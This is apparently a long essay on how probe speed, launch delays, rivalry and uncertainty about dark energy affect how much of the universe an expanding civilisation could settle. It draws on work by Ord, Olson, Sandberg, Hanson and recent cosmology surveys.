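The trade-off strongly favours waiting if the wait produces faster probes. Ord says that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. This threshold is cautious because volume depends on the cube of speed. With waypoints, an improvement of one part in 16.6 billion would be enough. An expander that waited a million years to make its probes 0.1% faster would gain about 0.3% in volume from the extra speed and lose 0.018% from the delay.

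With waypoints, an expander that had only fusion rockets could wait up to about 3.5 billion years for antimatter rockets and still settle more than if it relied on fusion throughout. With single launches, it could wait about nine billion years. It could also launch fusion probes at once and send antimatter probes later, but the early probes would gain it very little. If the antimatter probes left a million years later, they would overtake the fusion probes within about 4 million light-years, before either had reached the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group.

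Waiting for faster probes becomes pointless as probes approach the speed of light. An expander that uses waypoints can gain at most the remaining gap to light speed, about 1/(2γ²) of c, so the longest worthwhile wait is about 16.6 billion/(2γ²) years. That is about 170 million years at 0.99c, 900,000 years at a γ of 96 and 26 years at a γ of 18,000. These are upper limits because no probe can reach the speed of light.

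The same calculation applies to gathering resources before the main launch. If an expander spent 100,000 years settling the Milky Way first, it would lose about two parts in 100,000 of the reachable volume. It would gain more than it lost if the extra energy made its probes faster by more than six parts in a million.

### The price of deliberation

If a value-burdened expander has fast probes ready but spends a thousand years deciding what they should do, it loses about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume. Flying six parts in 100 million slower with waypoints would lose it the same amount. That speed difference is smaller than the one part in a million found earlier for a flight of a billion light-years, because the setback from a late start doesn't grow with distance. If the expander deliberated for a million years, it would lose one part in 5,500, equivalent to flying 60 parts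 in a million slower.

In absolute terms, the expander loses about 3,600 galaxies by debating for a thousand years and about 3.6 million by debating for a million. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the relative loss is what matters, though he acknowledges that such numbers might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". A thousand years of thought would more than make up for the lost territory if it improved what the expander did with each galaxy, or raised the chance of a successful launch, by more than one part in 5.5 million.

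This argument assumes that an expander values territory roughly in proportion to its size and doesn't mind getting it later. Someone who cared much less about the distant future might object to the delay, but would also have little reason to care about galaxies that no probe could reach for billions of years.

A civilisation that waits also risks destroying itself before it expands. If that risk were one in a million each year while it stayed at home, a thousand years of waiting would reduce its expected territory by about 0.1%, which is 5,500 times the loss from receding galaxies. Settling a few nearby stars first could reduce the danger if a disaster in one system was unlikely to spread to the others, and the civilisation could keep debating what to do about the distant galaxies in the meantime.

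## What a slower expander loses to a faster rival

With no rival, an expander that flies one part in a million slower than it could loses about 60,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If a rival leaves the same place on the same day and flies at full speed, the slower expander loses nearly all 20 billion. The rival reaches every galaxy first, by about a thousand years at a distance of a billion light-years, and if the first to arrive owns the galaxy, the length of the lead makes no difference.

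Olson defends that rule for whole galaxies. Self-replicating craft would fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to fly between galaxies, so he expects a thin boundary between two domains, with only an occasional shared galaxy along it. The calculations below separately assume that a later arrival can't drive out the first.

### Where the two fronts meet

Two expanders rarely start from exactly the same spot. Suppose their homes are a distance D apart and they launch at the same moment, with the slower one flying at 1 − ε times the speed of the faster. The expansion of space slows both fronts equally on the comoving grid, so at any moment the slower front has covered 1 − ε times as much grid as the faster. The slower expander wins a site if

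distance from its own home < (1 − ε) × distance from the rival's home

The points that both expanders reach at the same time form a sphere around the slower expander's home. The sphere's surface is about D/2 from that home on the side facing the rival and about D/ε from it on the opposite side. The faster front goes around the slower one and closes behind it, so the rival takes everything outside the sphere.

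The distance D/ε comes from comparing two lengths. Take a far-off site at distance r, in a direction that makes an angle θ with the line pointing straight away from the rival. The slower expander's route is shorter by about D cos θ, but its rival gains εr on the way. The slower expander therefore wins as long as

εr < D cos θ, or r < (D/ε) cos θ

The share it keeps depends on whether D/ε lies inside the edge of the reachable region, at R = 16.6 billion light-years. If it does, the slower expander holds a complete sphere of diameter D/ε, and dividing the volumes gives

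share ≈ ⅛ (D/εR)³

If D/ε is larger than R, the race ends before the faster front can close the sphere. The slower expander then reaches the edge in every direction where cos θ is greater than εR/D. Writing u for cos θ and adding up all directions,

share ≈ ½ ∫ min(1, uD/εR)³ du, from u = 0 to 1

= ½ (1 − ¾ εR/D)

The two formulas agree when D/ε = R, where each gives one eighth. Both assume that D is much smaller than R. The table applies them to two factions in one solar system, to neighbouring stars, to the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, and to two civilisations a billion light-years apart. "None" means less than one galaxy at the average density of galaxies.

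| Starting distance | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻⁹ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 astronomical unit (Earth to Sun) | about 2 galaxies | none | none | none | none |
| 10 light-years | 49.9% | 2.7% | none | none | none |
| 2.5 million light-years | 50% | 50% | 49.8% | 0.04% | 0.00004% |
| 1 billion light-years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% | 44% |

The last row is rough, because at that distance each side can reach some galaxies that the other can't. At equal speeds, each side would get about 52% of its own reachable region. With a 1% gap in speed, the slower side would get 44.7%.

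Shulman's illustrative speed gap of one part in a trillion is harmless in his example, where the expanders start 10 light-years apart. The same gap is ruinous for the slower of two factions that start in one solar system, because the faster one encloses it within 16 million light-years, not far outside the Local Group. This second case probably matters most, since worries about competition usually concern factions of a single civilisation.

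These shares assume that both sides keep a steady speed by stopping at waypoints. If they use single-launch probes instead, the gap in distance covered grows from about ε near home to γε near the edge, so at 0.99c a given speed gap is up to seven times as damaging.

### What a head start is worth

If the slower expander launches a time τ before its rival, it begins with a lead of cτ in every direction. The condition for winning a site becomes

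εr < D cos θ + cτ

If two factions start from the same place, D is zero, and the slower one wins every site nearer than cτ/ε, where τ is its head start. To win everything out to the edge of the reachable region, it needs a head start of εR/c, which is about six days for a speed gap of one part in a trillion. With a head start of only three days, it would win the sites within half that radius, which is an eighth of the volume, and its faster rival would take the rest.

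Within a solar system, a launch delay of a few minutes can matter more than position. Light crosses one astronomical unit in a little over eight minutes, so if two factions start that far apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, one that launches ten minutes late finds its rival ahead of it in every direction. If they start ten light-years apart, the same thing happens with a delay of about ten years.

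The speed gaps in the next table come from the earlier estimates of what other aims might add to a probe or take from its energy budget. For each gap, the table shows how far the slower expander gets before a rival from a star 10 light-years away closes it off, and the head start that would let it hold every reachable galaxy against a rival from the same place.

| Burden | Speed gap | Closed off at | Head start needed |
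|---|---|---|---|
| A gigabyte of goals, 30-gram probe at 0.99c | 3 × 10⁻¹² | beyond the edge | 18 days |
| One stored mind, same probe | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 million light-years | 10,000 years |
| A tenth of the launch energy kept back, γ = 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 million light-years | 100,000 years |
| A tenth of the launch energy kept back, antimatter rocket at 0.99c | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 14,000 light-years | 12 million years |

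Only the first of these burdens is small enough that expanders from neighbouring stars would get nearly equal shares of territory. The others would reduce a lone expander's territory very little, but against an unburdened rival they would confine it to its own part of the universe, and in the last case to its own part of the galaxy.

Deliberating also seems to lose far more territory when there is a rival. A lone expander that debates for a thousand years loses about one part in 5.5 million of its territory. If an equally fast rival in the same system launches at the start of that millennium, the debaters lose everything. They can still recover if the wait improves their probes. If their probes were one part in a million faster than the rival's, they would overtake it a billion light-years out and win 99.98% of the reachable volume. A faction that deliberates is therefore betting that its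 rival won't make the same improvement and send a second wave.

### How far chance helps

Real probes' arrival times would vary, which the calculations so far ignore. Suppose two factions leave the same place together and their arrival times at a given galaxy vary independently, each with a standard deviation of ten years. At a galaxy a billion light-years away, a speed gap of one part in a trillion gives the faster side an average lead of about nine hours, so the slower side still arrives first almost half the time. A gap of one part in a billion gives an average lead of one year, and the slower side arrives first 47% of the time. At one part in a hundred million, that falls to 24%. At one part in a million, the average lead is a thousand years, far too long for this variation to overcome.

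Luck matters less at greater distances because the expansion of space stretches the faster expander's lead during the flight, so a random delay shortly before arrival must be longer to erase it. An expander can also reduce the role of chance by sending several probes to each galaxy, since only the earliest arrival counts. Delays that affect both sides, such as a dust cloud across a shared route, don't help the slower expander.

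The size of a galaxy may help the slower side more. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so settling a similar galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. Suppose the faster expander lands a thousand years ahead, and the slower one lands 20,000 light-years away from it in the same galaxy. If both then spread at nearly light speed and keep the stars they reach first, the lead moves the boundary between them by only about 500 light-years. The slower expander would get nearly half the galaxy and would make its next launches from there instead of from home. It therefore loses much less if the first to reach each star owns that star than if the first to reach a galaxy owns all of it. The faster side could respond by scattering its first landings across the galaxy, or by sending a probe directly to every star.

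Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this race, the two-type Richardson model. Two competitors start from nearby points on an infinite grid. Each claims the empty points next to its own after random waiting times, which are shorter on average for the faster competitor, and keeps every point it claims. *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model* (Deijfen and Häggström, 2007) explains that either competitor may surround the other and stop its growth, or both may grow forever. Whatever their speeds, each has some chance of surrounding the other, because a lucky run of early moves can be enough. When the speeds are equal, there is also some chance that both grow forever.

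*No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model* (Amir, Elboim and Kozma, 2026) proves that on a flat grid this last outcome, in which both survive, has probability zero if the speeds differ at all. In the difficult case, the slower competitor has almost surrounded the faster and left it only a narrow, winding corridor. The proof shows that if the corridor stays narrow, random fluctuations eventually close it, and if it ever becomes wide enough, the faster competitor escapes and surrounds the slower. The question is still open in three dimensions, where the faster competitor could have many branches that split and merge. An older result, reported in the same paper, leaves at most a countable set of speed ratios at which both could survive.

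The theorem supports Shulman's concession that in an endless universe, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually keep two expanders from sharing the territory. It also allows the slower expander to win outright through early luck. But the theorem has little bearing on how territory is divided when a race ends early, and a frontier with widely spaced waypoints makes only about 50 hops before it reaches the edge. The model's waiting times also vary by about as much as their average, far more than flight times between galaxies would.

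### Unequal resources

The speed gap between two factions could come from wealth as well as values. Sandberg considers two groups that start together with different amounts of matter and energy. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its remaining resources to make them faster. It then arrives first everywhere, and the poorer group gets nothing. Earlier calculations showed that extra energy adds little speed near the speed of light, but even a small advantage is enough to arrive first when both groups start from the same point.

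The poorer group can try to win some territory by launching fewer, faster probes at a few desirable targets. If the richer group knows about the plan, it can concentrate its own launches in the same way and still win, though it must leave some other targets for later. The poorer group therefore benefits from secrecy and unpredictable choices of target. Since the richer group wins if both wait for mature technology, the poorer one also has reason to leave early and secretly.

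Once both groups can reach the practical speed limit, each launch is a gamble on whose probe arrives first or survives the trip. Either group may find it worthwhile to send many probes with a high chance of failure, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. The richer group can use its extra resources to take the safe targets and push the poorer group towards risky ones.

A group that begins with slower probes can also win by gathering resources nearby before its main launch. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first starts with 80% of a solar system's resources, flies at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The second could fly at only 0.55c if it launched immediately, and would take 361 years. It spends the first years gathering resources from nearby stars instead, where there is an average of 0.004 solar systems' worth per cubic light-year.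 The volume it can harvest grows as the cube of the time spent. It then uses everything it has collected for a much faster launch, and arrives after 214 years. To win, it must gather for at least seven years to reach a high enough speed, but for no more than 40, or the first group's lead becomes too great.

The example may not hold over such a short distance. No craft can cross 200 light-years in less than 200 years, so the second group has at most 40 years for everything besides the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a newly arrived probe would need about 40 years to start using local resources, which would use up all of that time. This problem disappears over longer distances. On a trip of two million light-years, a probe at 0.83c arrives about 410,000 years after light, which leaves a rival plenty of time.

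Sandberg calls the first group's direct launch a major strategic mistake, because that group could have sent its own faster probes to the same nearby stars and claimed them first. The example therefore doesn't show that slower expanders can generally win this way, only that the order in which a group claims territory can matter more than the speed of its first probes. A value-burdened expander that gathers energy for its second launch could beat a pure expander that heads straight for the horizon.

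### Arriving early or using the territory early

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, accounts for both the speed of settlers' craft and the time settlers spend harvesting energy, as Hanson's model does.

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) models the trade-off between expanding faster and using territory sooner. Civilisations appear at random throughout the universe, spread in all directions at a steady speed, and put each region to use after a fixed delay. A region counts as taken only once its settlers are using it. One strategy expands at 0.5c with a delay of 10 million years, and the other at 0.52c with a delay of 100 million years.

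A civilisation that appears early, while the universe is still mostly empty, ends up with more territory if it chooses the faster strategy, but one that appears late does better with the shorter delay because its neighbours will soon block its expansion. Across the universe, civilisations with the shorter delay hold more territory at first, and the faster ones overtake them later.

A rough calculation explains the switch. If we ignore the expansion of space, the strategy at 0.52c must cover about 1.2 billion light-years before its extra speed makes up for 90 million years of extra delay. In Olson's standard scenario, which has similar settings, a civilisation that appears today ends up with an average of 0.31 cubic billion light-years, the volume of a sphere about 420 million light-years in radius. It would therefore meet its neighbours long before the extra speed made up for the delay. A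 civilisation among the first to appear can expect several hundred times the average volume of one that appears today.

This comparison matters for value-burdened expanders because they want to use territory anyway. If a place belongs to whoever uses it first, an expander that stops to build on what it has reached loses less than Hanson's model suggests. But if landing is enough to claim a place, the faster strategy carries no penalty for using territory late.

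### Rivals from distant galaxies

Small speed gaps matter much less between civilisations that started far apart. In Olson's model, when delays are negligible, each type of expander's share of the universe is proportional to how often that type appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. An expander that is 1% slower than its neighbours therefore takes about 3% less territory on average, whereas it would lose nearly all of its territory to a rival from its own star. Large gaps still matter a lot, since civilisations that expand at 0.01c would have to be 125,000 times as common as those at 0.5c to hold an equal share.

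Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, finds the same cubic rule in a simpler model with only the rate at which expanders appear, their speed and the earliest date they could appear. With that date set at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, expanders spreading at 0.1c would have filled half the universe by now if one in a million galaxies had produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would have been enough.

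A head start can matter far more than a difference in speed at these distances. In the paper that compared steady expansion with a map of galaxies, Olson considers a young civilisation that sees an older one beginning to expand just as it is about to launch probes. Both expand at the same speed v, the highest that technology allows. Their boundary is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilisation, because every point on it is closer to the younger civilisation's home than to the older one's by the distance the older front had already covered when the younger one launched.

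By the time the younger civilisation sees its rival, the rival's front is following close behind the light. If the older home is 3 billion light-years away and both sides expand at 0.99c, the front is already within 30 million light-years. When the starting distance is small compared with the reachable region, the younger civilisation gets roughly

½ (1 − v/c)

of the volume it could have settled alone. That volume grows as v³, so its final territory is proportional to v³(1 − v/c), which is greatest at v = 0.75c. Above that speed, better technology leaves the younger civilisation with less, since it helps the older one more.

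Olson's full formula gives somewhat larger shares for a rival 3 billion light-years away. The younger civilisation would get 35% of its uncontested territory at 0.5c, 16% at 0.75c, 6% at 0.9c and 0.6% at 0.99c. Distance provides little protection, since moving the rival from just beyond our own supercluster to 8 billion light-years away changes the final volume by no more than a factor of about two over a wide range of speeds. Two visible rivals are worse than one. If both are 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, then at any speed above about 0.76c the younger civilisation meets one of them in every direction before it reaches its maximum distance.

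These results apply only to a civilisation that can already see a rival expanding. Olson notes that fast expanders are hard to see before they arrive, because their fronts follow so closely behind their light. Seeing no expanders is therefore weak evidence that none are coming, but it may be evidence about how fast they would come.

### What an empty sky suggests about speed

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. The model has three adjustable numbers: how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises with time.

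The steepness comes from the "hard steps" account of evolution, in which advanced life needs several developments, each so improbable that the typical wait for it exceeds the lifetime of a planet. The chance of completing n such steps by time t then rises as tⁿ. Hanson and his co-authors take n = 6 as their middle estimate. Because many stars will last far longer than the Sun, this rule implies that most civilisations should appear long after ours. The team explains our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the space where later ones could have appeared.

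The speed estimate comes from the fact that we see no such civilisations. In the model, they control a third to a half of the universe at the typical time when a new one appears. If they expanded slowly, many of their regions should look enormous in our sky. If they expand at nearly light speed, most civilisations close enough for us to see would already have reached us, and we wouldn't be here to see them. Hanson and colleagues find that an empty sky is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

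The model gives every grabby civilisation the same speed, so it can't be used to work out what a slower one would lose. The team argues that competitive pressure and the uniformity of space on large scales would bring expanders to a common speed. That fits the view that all expanders face nearly the same maximum speed, but the common speed is an assumption of the model.

Several critics reject the hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none, and that the timing of human origins depended on when Earth's environment became suitable for each stage. Kipping considers this criticism serious enough to reduce the impact of the grabby aliens model. If it is right, a deadline is no longer needed to explain why we appeared so early. Grabby civilisations could then be so rare that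 seeing none would be unsurprising, however fast they expand.

Tristan Cook, who replicated and extended the model, attacked the argument from our early date in a different way. He argued that, since our planet is only 4.5 billion years old, there probably weren't both many hard steps and much longer-lived habitable planets. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the two are incompatible only if there is no deadline, which is the team's own point. This seems fair, but it leaves the deadline as one explanation among others. The team itself accepts that there could be very few hard steps, or that habitable planets might not last long.

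The speed estimate also assumes that we would notice an alien domain. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without obviously changing the sky, in which case we can infer little about expansion from the lack of visible domains. Hanson and his co-authors agree that current observations can't constrain the speed if the changes are subtle. This looks like the estimate's weakest assumption, since nobody knows what a settled galaxy would look like.

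In a video that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on the same blog, Kipping objected that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens expanding at nearly light speed. The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that long before we meet any aliens, we will learn from engineering how fast we can travel, and that the high speeds in the model are inferred from data, not assumed. The energy estimates given earlier support Hanson on energy, at least for a civilisation that can use most of a star's output, but it is less certain that shielding would work over hundreds of millions of years.

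Another argument suggests that top speeds are low. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) apply the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle which favours hypotheses on which more observers in our situation exist. Slow expanders leave more empty space for civilisations like ours to appear in, so applying the principle means dividing the probability of each possible top speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who started out equally confident in 0.1c and 0.9c would then be 99.9% confident in 0.1c.

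A perfect search of the sky that found nobody would cancel this shift, because slow expanders would be both common and easy to see. A partial search would cancel only part of it. By Olson and Ord's formula, finding nobody reduces the confidence in an expansion speed of 0.1c from 99.9% to 63% if the search would have found half of all visible expanders, and to 88% if it would have found a tenth. Olson and Ord leave open how complete existing surveys are, so the principle could still outweigh Hanson and his co-authors' evidence for high speeds.

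If the grabby aliens model is roughly right, a slower faction would also have to stay ahead of a rival from the same home over a much shorter distance. The model predicts that each civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that ours could meet others in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density the team uses, a domain of that size would have a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years, compared with 16.6 billion in an otherwise empty universe. With a speed gap of one part in a trillion, the slower faction would need a head start of at most 13 hours, rather than six days. If it began 10 light-years from its rival, its speed gap could be about ten times larger than in an empty universe before the rival enclosed it.

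## How the answer depends on dark energy and the fate of the universe

A slower expander often keeps its share only because no front can get further than a distance R, which is about 16.6 billion light-years in the standard model. A faster rival that starts a distance D away has to advance about D/ε before its front closes behind the slower one, and it can't do so if that distance is greater than R. The value of R depends on how dark energy behaves over the next hundred billion years and more, which nobody can observe.

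A larger reach R never takes territory from the slower expander, which wins the sites it can reach inside a sphere of diameter D/ε, however space expands. The extra reach adds territory further out, and more than half of that always goes to the faster expander. Cosmology therefore affects the slower expander's share more than the amount it holds. An expander that mainly wants many people to live good lives somewhere can welcome a large R, but one that fears what its rival will do with the remaining territory has reason to prefer a small R.

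### From dark energy to a radius

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Davis writes that this density changes as a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor. As space expands, the density therefore stays constant if w = −1, falls if w is above −1, and rises if w is below −1.

For a flat universe containing matter and dark energy, the reach of light is

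R = (c/H₀) ∫ da / (a² √(Ωₘa⁻³ + (1 − Ωₘ)a^(−3(1+w)))), from a = 1 to infinity

H₀ is the present expansion rate and Ωₘ is matter's present share of the total density. The square root gives the expansion rate at each later size of the universe, relative to today's. The table uses Olson's values of about 0.31 for Ωₘ and 14.5 billion light-years for c/H₀, and varies only w.

| w | R (billion light-years) | Reachable volume compared with w = −1 | Share of volume lost per year of delay |
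|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 19.6 | 164% | 1 part in 6.5 billion |
| −1 | 16.6 | 100% | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| −1.1 | 14.4 | 65% | 1 part in 4.8 billion |
| −1.5 | 9.4 | 18% | 1 part in 3.1 billion |

Changing dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, w, by 0.1 alters the reachable volume by a third or more but has little effect on the competition between expanders. If two rivals start 10 light-years apart, the faster one needs a speed advantage of D/R, as a fraction of the speed of light, to just surround the slower one, where D is their initial separation and R is the maximum reachable distance. That advantage is 5 parts in 10 billion for w = −0.9 and 7 parts in 10 billion for w = −1.1.

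R grows rapidly as w rises further. It is 68 billion light-years at w = −0.5 and has no limit at w = −1/3 or above, where dark energy no longer accelerates the expansion. If acceleration ends for good while space keeps expanding, the scale factor grows at most at a steady rate, like 1 + kt. Light then gains at least c/(1 + kt) of grid per year, and although these gains keep shrinking, their sum grows without limit. A universe that expands forever therefore has a finite R only if the acceleration persists. Persistent acceleration is almost always enough to make R finite, except when it is so weak that growth barely outpaces a steady rate.

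### What astronomers know in late 2026

Astronomers infer w from the past expansion of space. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure cosmic distances. It relies on a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe, which made galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light-years apart on the comoving grid. Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae also give distances, because their true brightness is nearly uniform after corrections. Astronomers use the microwave background to determine conditions in the early universe.

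To test whether dark energy changes, researchers usually fit the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where w₀ is the value today and wₐ measures how much it has changed. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The latest DESI analysis, by Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, adds a measurement from hydrogen gas that absorbs the light of distant quasars. Structures in the gas should look the same size along the line of sight as across it, on average, and only the right expansion history makes them do so. The team prefers changing dark energy at 2.7σ from DESI and the microwave background, and at 3.2σ with supernovae added. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference as strong as 3.2σ about once in 700 tries. Physicists usually ask for 5σ before they announce a discovery.

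The strength of the preference used to depend heavily on which collection of supernovae researchers added. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace how that strength changed as several teams revised the collections, and merge two of the collections into a new set of 2,884 supernovae.

| Supernova set, combined with DESI and the microwave background | Original preference | After revision | Main revision |
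|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ | Masses of host galaxies |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ | Masses of host galaxies |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ | Calibration and dust |
| Unite (Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey merged) | – | 3.3σ | – |

The sets now agree, but at a lower level than the highest early figure. The best fit to the merged set, which also includes a ruler measurement from the Dark Energy Survey, is w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. A Bayesian comparison using the same data, which penalises a model for its extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favours changing dark energy.

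The supernova corrections remain in dispute. In 2025 several critics compared supernovae that appear in both Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey's set, and found that the brightness difference between near and distant ones differed between the two sets. The survey's researchers replied that most of the change came from better models of supernovae and their host galaxies. They added that the critics had compared individual supernovae without accounting for the correction for faint ones that a survey misses, which is smaller for the newer sample because that sample is more complete. Many of the people who defend the sets also built them, so an independent sample would be more persuasive than another reply. Nearby supernovae matter most in this dispute. When Camilleri and colleagues dropped the 687 nearest, about a quarter of the sample, the best fit from supernovae alone moved by about 2σ.

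The combined result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The Dark Energy Survey's revision shifted the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but lowered the combined preference for changing dark energy by 1σ. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) reports that replacing the galaxy data with older data lowers the preference to between 2σ and 3.5σ, and that one broad review of the data combinations found no evidence that dark energy changes.

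Astronomers are divided. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she is "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that the expansion isn't accelerating now, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, both report that this claim hasn't held up.

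Better data should come in 2027. DESI finished its planned five-year map in April 2026, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Berkeley Lab (2026), which manages it, expects the first dark-energy results from the full map in 2027. Europe's Euclid space telescope mission released images, spectra and catalogues of about a billion objects in November 2026. It has no cosmology results yet because the measurements they require will follow in June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

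### Why the fits can't be extended forward

If the best fit holds in the future, acceleration will end in about 10 billion years, when space has grown to 1.8 times its present size. Dark energy will then decline exponentially and matter will dominate, so the formula for R gives no limit.

But the formula was chosen as a convenient way to describe the past, where a lies between 0 and 1 and w stays between w₀ + wₐ and w₀. In the future a grows without limit, and so does w. With the best-fit numbers, w passes 1 when space has grown about fourfold, although an ordinary field with positive energy can't have w above 1. The far future also depends entirely on the sign of wₐ. If wₐ is negative, dark energy disappears. If it is even slightly positive, the density of dark energy eventually grows without limit and tears everything apart. If it is exactly zero and w₀ stays at −0.86, R is about 21 billion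 light-years. Without the microwave background, Camilleri and colleagues' fit gives wₐ = −0.47 with an uncertainty of about 0.4, so even the sign is uncertain.

García-García and colleagues explain why a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. In most theories of changing dark energy, a field rolls slowly down a slope of potential energy. Over cosmic history, the field has rolled such a short way that observations reveal little more than the slope's local height, steepness and curvature. The team compares a wave-shaped potential with the quadratic curve that matches it near the crest, and finds the two practically indistinguishable over the stretch the field has covered.

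These two curves lead to opposite fates for the universe. The wave has its minimum at zero energy, so dark energy would fade and the universe would expand forever, but more and more slowly. The quadratic falls below zero, and negative energy would eventually make the universe collapse. García-García and colleagues expect the next generation of surveys to tighten the limits without removing this ambiguity. They also find that the simplest rolling fields are only marginally distinguishable from constant dark energy. Some of the more elaborate fields fit slightly better, but these predict extra forces that Solar System tests constrain.

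An expander planning its launch would face the same difficulty, because it could measure the past perfectly and still not know whether the territory it could reach was finite.

### Four futures for the race

The table applies the earlier share formulas to an example of each future, with speed gaps chosen so that the differences show.

| Future | Example | Reach of light (billion light-years) | Slower side's share, rival 10 light-years away, ε = 10⁻⁹ | Slower side's share, rival 2.5 million light-years away, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
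|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dark energy | w = −1 | 16.6 | 2.7% | 25% |
| Fading dark energy | Best fit, extended forward | 340 in 10 trillion years, then no limit | 0.0003%, and falling | 0.005%, and falling |
| Recollapse | The universe ends in 20 billion years | 15 to 22 | 1% to 4% | 17% to 28% |
| Ever-stronger dark energy | w = −1.5 | 9.4 | 15% | 36% |

**Constant dark energy** is still the standard assumption, and under it the earlier results apply unchanged. A lone expander loses 3ε. A rival adds substantially to that loss only if its speed advantage is comparable to D/R or larger, which means 6 parts in 10 billion for neighbouring stars and 1.5 parts in 10,000 for the Milky Way and Andromeda.

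If **dark energy fades**, a lone expander with waypoints eventually reaches every galaxy, however slow it is and however late it leaves, so it loses time but no territory. If it has a rival, any lasting speed gap eventually reduces the slower side's share to almost nothing, as Shulman concedes for an endless universe. This is true whether the rival started 10 light-years away or 2.5 million. If both started at the same place, no head start can prevent it.

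With Shulman's illustrative gap of one part in a trillion and a rival 10 light-years away, the faster front would need about 10¹⁷ years to surround the slower expander. Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimated in 1997 that the smallest stars will shine for about 10 trillion (10¹³) years. By then a front near the speed of light would have covered some 340 billion light-years, and the slower expander would still hold about 49% of everything settled. If only places where stars still shine are worth having, the stars' lifetimes limit expansion to about 20 times the standard R. A lone expander would then lose 3ε again, and a year's delay would lose it only one part in 110 billion.

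Planets, dead stars and black holes hold energy that a civilisation could use long after the last star burns out. Constant dark energy also limits how cold the universe can get, because the cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Without a horizon there is no such limit, so an expander that wants to compute at low temperatures would have even more reason to care about the distant future. For such an expander, the argument that small speed gaps don't matter fails if dark energy fades.

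Even if light can reach any distance, a coasting probe may not, because its momentum falls as space expands. In a universe dominated by matter, this is enough to give it a finite range. If the best fit held forever, a probe launched once at 0.99c would never get beyond about 165 billion light-years. Only expanders that stop and accelerate again could keep advancing, so the number of stops and everything that happens at them would matter more than in the standard model.

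**Recollapse** would limit the time available for settlement. In a 2025 paper on the lifespan of the universe, Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model that combines a very light field with a negative constant energy. In their best fit, space expands for about 11 billion more years, then shrinks to nothing about 20 billion years from now. A smooth curve through those dates gives light a total reach of very roughly 15 to 22 billion light-years. This is at most slightly smaller than the reach in the standard model, because distances shrink during the contraction and coasting probes regain speed.

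Much of that reach would be useless, because a galaxy settled shortly before the end leaves almost no time to live in it. By the turning point, light would have covered only about half the standard R, and so about an eighth of the volume. An expander in such a universe should count galaxies multiplied by the years it can use them. If we ignore changes in the size of space, this total is proportional to v³T⁴, where T is the time remaining. A lone expander that is slower by a fraction ε still loses a fraction 3ε of the total. With 20 billion years left, a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, close to the standard figure.

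A deadline hurts Shulman's plan of racing first and living well afterwards. An expander that settled a galaxy a billion years from now but left it idle until the turning point would waste 10 of the 19 billion years available there. Hanson's version, in which settlers start using a site once it no longer affects the race, would waste less.

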